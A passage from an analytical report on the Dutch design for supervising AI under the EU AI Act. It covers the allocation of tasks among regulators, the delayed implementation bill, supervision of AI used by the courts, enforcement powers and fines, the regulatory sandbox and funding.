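The AP and the RDI wanted to build expertise on general-purpose models and share it with the other authorities, but had not decided whether to do this jointly or divide the subjects between them. It was also unclear whether Dutch law would have to provide a basis for passing complaints to the AI Office. The EDPB had noticed a related gap at European level, where the AI Act provided no clear coordination between the AI Office and data protection authorities, which keep their own powers over any model that processes personal data.

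### A defective grading system

The final advice uses an example from education to show why the authorities would have to consult each other. In the example, nearly all Dutch secondary schools use the same high-risk AI system to assess their pupils' performance. It then turns out that the system does not meet the AI Act's product requirements and may discriminate against some pupils.

Under the proposed allocation, the AP would be the market surveillance authority. It could instruct the producer to recall and repair the system, and restrict its sale and use in the meantime. As Meuwese and Wolswinkel explain, an authority that finds a system in breach must require the company to correct it within a set period. The AP would therefore have to act on a breach even if schools depended on the system.

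Such an order would stop schools from using the system to assess pupils. If the order came shortly before schools decide who moves up a year, they might have no good alternative in time. But if the system stayed in use, it might continue to treat some pupils unfairly. The education inspectorate is better placed than the AP to judge how schools would cope, so the supervisors wanted the two to coordinate. The intervention should control the harm while allowing teaching to continue.

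The fault may also lie partly with the schools. A school might use a well-made AI system for something it was not designed to do, or fail to check the system's results. The inspectorate could then act under education law, while the AP could deal with the maker or the school under the AI Act. In their May letter, the supervisors said they wanted to agree in advance on how to decide which of them should act. The inspectorate would also pass on problems it saw in schools and have a say in the AP's priorities.

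### One agreement and several smaller ones

The AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules provide for cooperation among market surveillance authorities and with fundamental-rights authorities, but sector supervisors can probably rely on these rules only to a limited extent. The education inspectorate, for example, has no formal place in the system of market surveillance. Without a further legal basis, the inspectorate and the AP might be unable to tell each other about an investigation.

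The supervisors therefore asked for a broad legal basis for one multilateral cooperation agreement. It would cover:

- when they inform each other of incidents, risks and investigations
- what they do when several of them have powers in the same case
- how they interpret terms and advise one another
- how they handle disagreements about an intervention
- practical matters such as staff, funding and research facilities

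Supervisors could also make bilateral agreements. The AP and the education inspectorate, for example, could set out how they divide their work. The agreements should prevent duplicate information requests to supervised organisations and overlapping interventions.

The supervisors also wanted the implementation act to let them all share the information they need, while protecting personal data, trade secrets and intellectual property. Financial supervision would need special treatment because the law restricts what the AFM and DNB can pass on. The AP and the RDI would have a statutory task to coordinate the whole arrangement.

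This would remove obstacles, but it would not give anyone the final say. The supervisors are independent of one another and have different legal foundations, and they wanted to work out the contents of the agreement themselves. If the AP wanted to stop the grading system at once and the inspectorate wanted to wait, the agreement could prescribe a procedure and require them to talk. It remained unclear whether that procedure could bind the AP. MPs had asked much the same question about the DCA in 2023, but the stakes were now higher because one of the parties could take a product away from nearly every secondary school.

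### How distributed the design is

In its November press release, *Final opinion on supervision of AI* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens presented the design as "sectoral and centrally coordinated" and assured organisations that they could keep dealing with the supervisors they knew. The RDI had taken the same position in its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI*, written for MPs shortly before the final advice. It urged them to put the sector supervisor first, because sector knowledge is necessary to weigh the risks properly. Its examples were financial institutions, medical equipment and traffic management systems.

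The description fits those examples but fits Annex III as a whole much less well, because the AP would be the only market surveillance authority for six of the eight areas and would share a seventh. It would also enforce nearly all the prohibitions and transparency obligations. Sector supervisors would keep their existing powers, but most of the new powers outside product law would go to the AP. Schools and employers at least already know the AP from data protection.

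There are good reasons for this concentration. A company that sells recruitment software to banks, hospitals and ministries would deal with one main authority, and the country would not need half a dozen teams of scarce specialists. The inspectorates that would have received the work under the other option had also helped conclude that it did not suit them. Their view carries some weight, although they may also have been reluctant to take on a large new task without a promise of funding.

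One objection is that the AI Act is product law, while the AP is a data protection body. The AP and the RDI acknowledged in May 2024 that product supervision works differently from supervision under the GDPR, and that the AP would have to set it up separately. The product inspectorates know far more about recalls and technical standards than the AP does. But Meuwese and Wolswinkel note that AI is an awkward product because several parties may develop, adapt and integrate it before anyone uses it. A product inspectorate would have had to learn about discrimination, just as the AP has to learn about recalls. The RDI's technical support makes the AP's task easier.

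Besides enforcing the GDPR and coordinating algorithm supervision, the AP would also become a market surveillance authority and one of the country's fundamental-rights authorities. As a fundamental-rights authority, it would be entitled to information and cooperation from market surveillance authorities, but for most of Annex III it would itself be the market surveillance authority. The supervisors said the AP would have to take account of this overlap in its internal organisation. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which they also proposed as a fundamental-rights authority, would provide an outside check because it would have the same rights to information.

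The overlap with the consumer authority ACM is harder to resolve. The ACM enforces consumer law and the EU's Digital Services Act, both of which already restrict misleading practices. A web shop whose AI system manipulates customers could therefore face action from the ACM under consumer law and from the AP under the AI Act. The supervisors argued that the bans also concern privacy and surveillance, and that the AP and the ACM should align their strategies.

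In October 2025 the two jointly called on organisations to let customers speak to a human as well as a chatbot, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025) reported. This shows that they can work together, but agreeing on a public message is easier than agreeing on who should investigate a particular company.

After the government had largely adopted the advice, MPs criticised the design in the written questions in Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The liberal VVD asked why the government was spreading supervision over so many authorities. The Christian Democrats also feared fragmentation, but they asked whether the AP could handle such a broad task as well. The right-wing party JA21 asked which supervisor would take the lead where powers overlapped, and how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination. JA21's questions concern the weakest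 part of the advice, which relies on agreements that the supervisors had yet to write.

The final advice left several other points open:

- The AP was to supervise AI in the justice system, but the AI Act forbids any interference with the independence of the courts. The supervisors had not worked out how to combine the two.
- The AI Act defines critical infrastructure more narrowly than some other EU laws do, so part of what usually counts as critical would escape the high-risk requirements.
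- Nobody had yet established who should supervise AI in civil aviation security.
- The supervisors still had to work out how to handle incident reports and other reporting duties.
- They did not know how many people the product authorities would need, partly because product laws and the AI Act use different terms for the companies involved.

The supervisors did not want these points to delay the rest. They asked the ministers to prioritise the legal basis for cooperation and the designation of market surveillance authorities, above all for the prohibited practices, because those bans would apply within three months.

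## The implementation bill and the delay

The final advice reached the government in November 2024, nine months before the EU deadline for designating authorities. In the published version, RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), the supervisors asked for money to start preparing while the ministries drafted the law, because the AI Act was already in force and its deadlines were strict. The draft implementation act went out for consultation on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after the deadline. It still had to go through the cabinet, the Council of State (which advises on bills) and both houses of parliament.

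State secretary Aerdts defended the delay in a letter of the same day, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). The government had wanted to design the supervision carefully, taking into account how the supervisors hoped to work, and had accepted that the Dutch act would probably come later than EU law requires. Aerdts also expected the EU to postpone some of the rules. These reasons do not fully explain the seventeen months, since the government was adopting most of the advice that the supervisors had already agreed on.

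Bills that implement EU law do not require a public consultation, according to a note by the ministry's Directie Digitale Economie, but officials thought one desirable because of the public interest in AI. It was to last six weeks, during which the intended authorities were to assess whether they could carry out and enforce the draft.

### What supervisors could enforce in the meantime

The delay prolonged the enforcement gap that the economic affairs minister had acknowledged in 2024. The AI Act's duties apply, but no Dutch authority can use the AI Act to impose a fine or order a system off the market until the implementation act is in force.

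How much the delay matters depends on which rules already apply. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The transparency obligations followed on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission also began enforcing the AI Act (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*). In November 2025, the Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest for Annex III and August 2028 at the latest for Annex I, in a package known as the AI omnibus. Aerdts planned to work the outcome of the EU negotiations into the bill where necessary. Later dates for high-risk systems give the Netherlands more time to appoint supervisors for those systems, but not for the prohibitions and most of the transparency obligations.

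Existing law fills part of the gap, since the AP keeps its GDPR powers and the ACM still enforces consumer law. If a web shop's chatbot poses as a human employee, the ACM may be able to treat this as misleading customers, even though it cannot enforce the AI Act's duty to tell them they are talking to a machine. It is harder to act against someone who publishes a realistic, unlabelled AI-made image of a flood that never happened. The image may contain no personal data and may not be used to sell anything, so neither data protection law nor consumer law offers an obvious way to intervene.

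In the written questions that the Tweede Kamer sent to Aerdts after the letter, the left-wing PRO group wrote that banned practices were still happening on a large scale, gave Meta's scraping of facial images as an example, and asked who had the power to intervene. Photographs of identifiable people are personal data, so the GDPR applies whether or not the scraping is banned under the AI Act. The AI Act's ban is narrower and covers only scraping to build or expand facial recognition databases. But Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, and under the GDPR the Irish data protection authority normally leads such cases.

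Several parties criticised the delay. PRO called it part of a pattern of late digital legislation. The Christian Democrats asked how companies and citizens could have legal certainty when the rules applied but the supervision was unfinished. JA21 wanted a list of what supervisors could and could not do in the interim. The VVD asked whether the Commission might start an infringement procedure, which can end before the EU's Court of Justice, and whether other member states were also late.

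### Separate supervision for the courts

Aerdts had written only that the government had adopted most of the supervisors' advice, so PRO also asked where the government had departed from it. The most visible difference is that the draft act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, has ten market surveillance authorities instead of the eight in the advice. The two additions are for AI in the courts.

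The supervisors had proposed the AP for this area but had not solved the problem of judicial independence. The draft gives most of the work to the procurator general at the Supreme Court, an independent official who already handles certain complaints about judges. The president of the Council of State's judicial division, which is one of the country's highest administrative courts, supervises that division's systems.

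Under Article 2.5 of the draft, these two authorities do not receive the others' powers, so they cannot enter premises, order corrections or impose fines under the act. Someone who believes that a court has breached the AI Act in its judicial work can write to the procurator general, who may ask the Supreme Court to investigate. The Supreme Court then decides whether there was a breach and gives written reasons. The procurator general can refuse a complaint if, for instance, it is clearly unfounded or unreasonably late. The procurator general can also start a case without a complaint. Complaints cannot be about the content of a judgment.

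This arrangement protects judges from a regulator that might appear before them, but it relies heavily on the judiciary to check itself. The president of the judicial division supervises the division's own AI, and the Supreme Court decides on complaints about its own systems. The draft also seems to leave similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, without a supervisory authority. The AI Act's category includes them, but the draft assigns only the systems of the courts and the procurator general's office.

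### A separate AI supervisor inside the AP

The supervisors had left the AP to decide how its internal organisation should take account of its several roles, but the government wants to set this out in law. Under Article 6.1 of the bill, one board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act. The board could take a decision under the act only if this member voted for it. The AP would also have to separate its AI Act staff from its other staff, except in shared services such as administration.

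Aerdts described AI supervision as independent of GDPR supervision and equal in rank to it. The arrangement addresses the objection that a data protection authority might treat every AI system mainly as a privacy problem. The AP's existing advisory council would also have to advise on trustworthy AI, including support for innovation.

The separation has a drawback, because the AP's experience with data protection was one of the main reasons for choosing the AP. A recruitment system that discriminates may breach both the AI Act and data protection law, and two groups of staff would then have to work on the same company. The board member's veto could also block a fine that the rest of the board supports. The Christian Democrats asked how the arrangement would work in practice, and the draft leaves most of that to the AP's own rules.

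### The minister and the RDI

The draft names the minister of economic affairs as the central contact point for the AI Act, whereas the letter names the RDI. The difference is mostly formal, because the RDI is part of the ministry and its officials act for the minister. For the same reason, the draft names ministers as the authorities for critical infrastructure, although the RDI and the ILT would carry out the supervision.

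The form still affects coordination, which the independent AP would legally share with a minister. After consulting the justice minister, that minister could also set policy rules for how the AP handles the sandbox and its cooperation with other authorities. The rules could not cover investigations, fines, or the AP's work on law enforcement, migration and democratic processes, where the AI Act sets special independence requirements.

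Two other differences between the letter and the draft look more like mistakes. Both concern financial institutions:

| Rules | Authorities in the letter | Authorities in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | AP and AFM | AP, AFM and DNB |
| Transparency obligations | AP, AFM and DNB | AP and AFM |

The letter matches the supervisors' advice in both rows. A later ministerial regulation is to limit each authority to certain kinds of companies, which could narrow DNB's role in enforcing the prohibitions. It could not give DNB a role in transparency, because it can only restrict the designations in the act. To achieve what the letter describes, the government has to change the bill.

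### The legal basis for cooperation

The supervisors had asked for a broad legal basis for one agreement among all of them, which the draft provides in part. It requires the national authorities under the AI Act to conclude and publish a cooperation protocol, which must include agreements on interpreting the act's terms as uniformly as possible. The authorities may also exchange the information they need for their tasks. A change to the financial supervision act lets the AFM and DNB use confidential information for AI supervision and pass it to the AP, within the limits of European secrecy rules.

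The bill provides less for cooperation with sector supervisors. The education inspectorate is not one of the national authorities, so the compulsory protocol does not include it. It could exchange information with the AP only if a ministerial regulation named both bodies for this purpose and the information was necessary for their legal tasks. In the case of the defective grading system, the inspectorate would therefore lack a firm legal basis for sharing its view of the consequences for schools with the AP until the ministry had written that regulation.

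D66 asked whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation or supervisory agendas. The draft would allow this by agreement. It also tasks the minister and the AP with building up knowledge and technical facilities that other authorities can use. But it contains no procedure for disputes and lets neither coordinator instruct another authority, so the act would not settle who has the final say, a question MPs first raised in 2023.

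### From an inspection to a fine

For AI in regulated products, the draft mainly amends existing statutes, such as those on medical devices and pleasure craft, so that the product inspectorates can use familiar powers. For most other AI systems, it creates new powers, partly by giving effect to the EU's market surveillance regulation of 2019.

If the AP suspected that a recruitment tool discriminated, its inspectors could start by demanding documents and visiting the maker unannounced. They could also buy the tool or gain access to it under a false identity. The false identity is useful because a company that knows it is dealing with an inspector could show a different version of the software from the one its customers use. The inspector must then write a report explaining why the false identity was necessary, which false details they gave and what the examination found.

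A start-up may operate from someone's home, which inspectors can enter without the resident's consent only if an examining judge has authorised it. The authority must explain to the judge why the entry is proportionate and why a less intrusive method would not be enough. Oddly, the draft lets the minister appeal if the judge refuses, even when the independent AP made the request. For orders concerning websites, the authority itself can appeal.

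If the system breaches the rules, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Under the AI Act, the company has at most fifteen working days to do this, or less where product law sets a shorter period. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system. It can also act against a maker who has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk, and against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

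An authority can enforce its orders by doing what the company has failed to do, at the company's expense. If a serious risk remains and nothing else works, it can order whoever controls a website or app to remove content, restrict access or show users a warning. If that party ignores the order, the authority can turn to an online service provider. Both steps require a judge's authorisation, and the authority may not order anyone to block or filter internet traffic.

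The draft sets no fine amounts of its own and refers to the maximums in the AI Act:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching the main duties for high-risk systems or the transparency obligations | €15 million or 3 percent |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1 percent |

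The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized companies. The authority must also consider circumstances such as the seriousness and duration of the breach. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, and the draft's article on fines makes no exception for them. A municipality or the tax authority could therefore be fined for misusing a high-risk system. The article contains no fine for breaches of the AI literacy duty, which requires organisations to make sure their staff know enough about the AI they use. Authorities could enforce that duty only through an order.

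### The sandbox

The AI Act required each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2026. The Dutch authorities are to run one sandbox jointly for all sectors. It would offer legal and technical advice but no computing facilities or data, and the authorities could not suspend any rules for participants.

Under the draft, each authority would advise on the kinds of systems it supervises. If several authorities are competent, any of them can admit the developer after informing the others. If a participant wants to reuse personal data under a special provision of the AI Act, the AP first advises on whether the conditions are met. Each authority can limit the capacity it makes available and must refuse applications that exceed the limit. The ministry can set admission criteria and fees later.

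D66 asked whether the sandbox would be accessible to start-ups and research institutes with little legal expertise. The VVD asked whether it would be ready in August 2026, and whether the government could declare all of the Netherlands a sandbox. D66's question is the more practical one because the authorities can decline applications, and a free place in the sandbox is worth most to a company that cannot afford lawyers.

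Companies can also test some high-risk systems on real users outside the sandbox, with an authority's approval. The draft allows tacit approval, which the AI Act leaves to member states, so a company may start the test if the authority does not respond within thirty days. This spares developers a long wait, but if the supervisor has too few staff, tests could go ahead without anyone having examined them.

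### The money

The government will submit the bill to parliament only once it is fully funded. In April the intended authorities were still working out what their new tasks would cost. Aerdts wrote that they might need extra money or might have to set new priorities within their existing budgets. PRO thought it unrealistic to expect the work to be done without considerably higher costs, and asked whether "fully funded" meant that the supervisors would get all the extra money they needed. D66 asked the government to agree that existing supervision should not suffer.

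The AP would take on the largest share of the work, but its budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). The cut of about 5 percent applies to the authority as a whole, and the government could still add money for the AI Act. The draft would also let authorities charge companies for supervision, at rates the ministry has yet to set. That income would start only after the implementation act came into force, but the authorities need to hire specialists before then.

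The Dutch cabinet wrote in its *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sent to parliament on 6 November, that far-reaching change through AI was already well under way. Eleven days later, three MPs pointed out in the Tweede Kamer's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026) that the government had reserved no money for the supervisors from 2028, although the AI Act obliges member states to give them adequate resources. They asked for an overview, before the spring budget memorandum of 2027, of what supervision would require.

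The ministry had planned to take the bill to the cabinet around the summer of 2026, then to the Council of State and after that to the lower house. The government has made funding a condition for that last step, and the money is still missing. If ministers leave the funding decision to the spring memorandum, the lower house will not receive the bill until then at the earliest, more than two years after the prohibitions began to apply.
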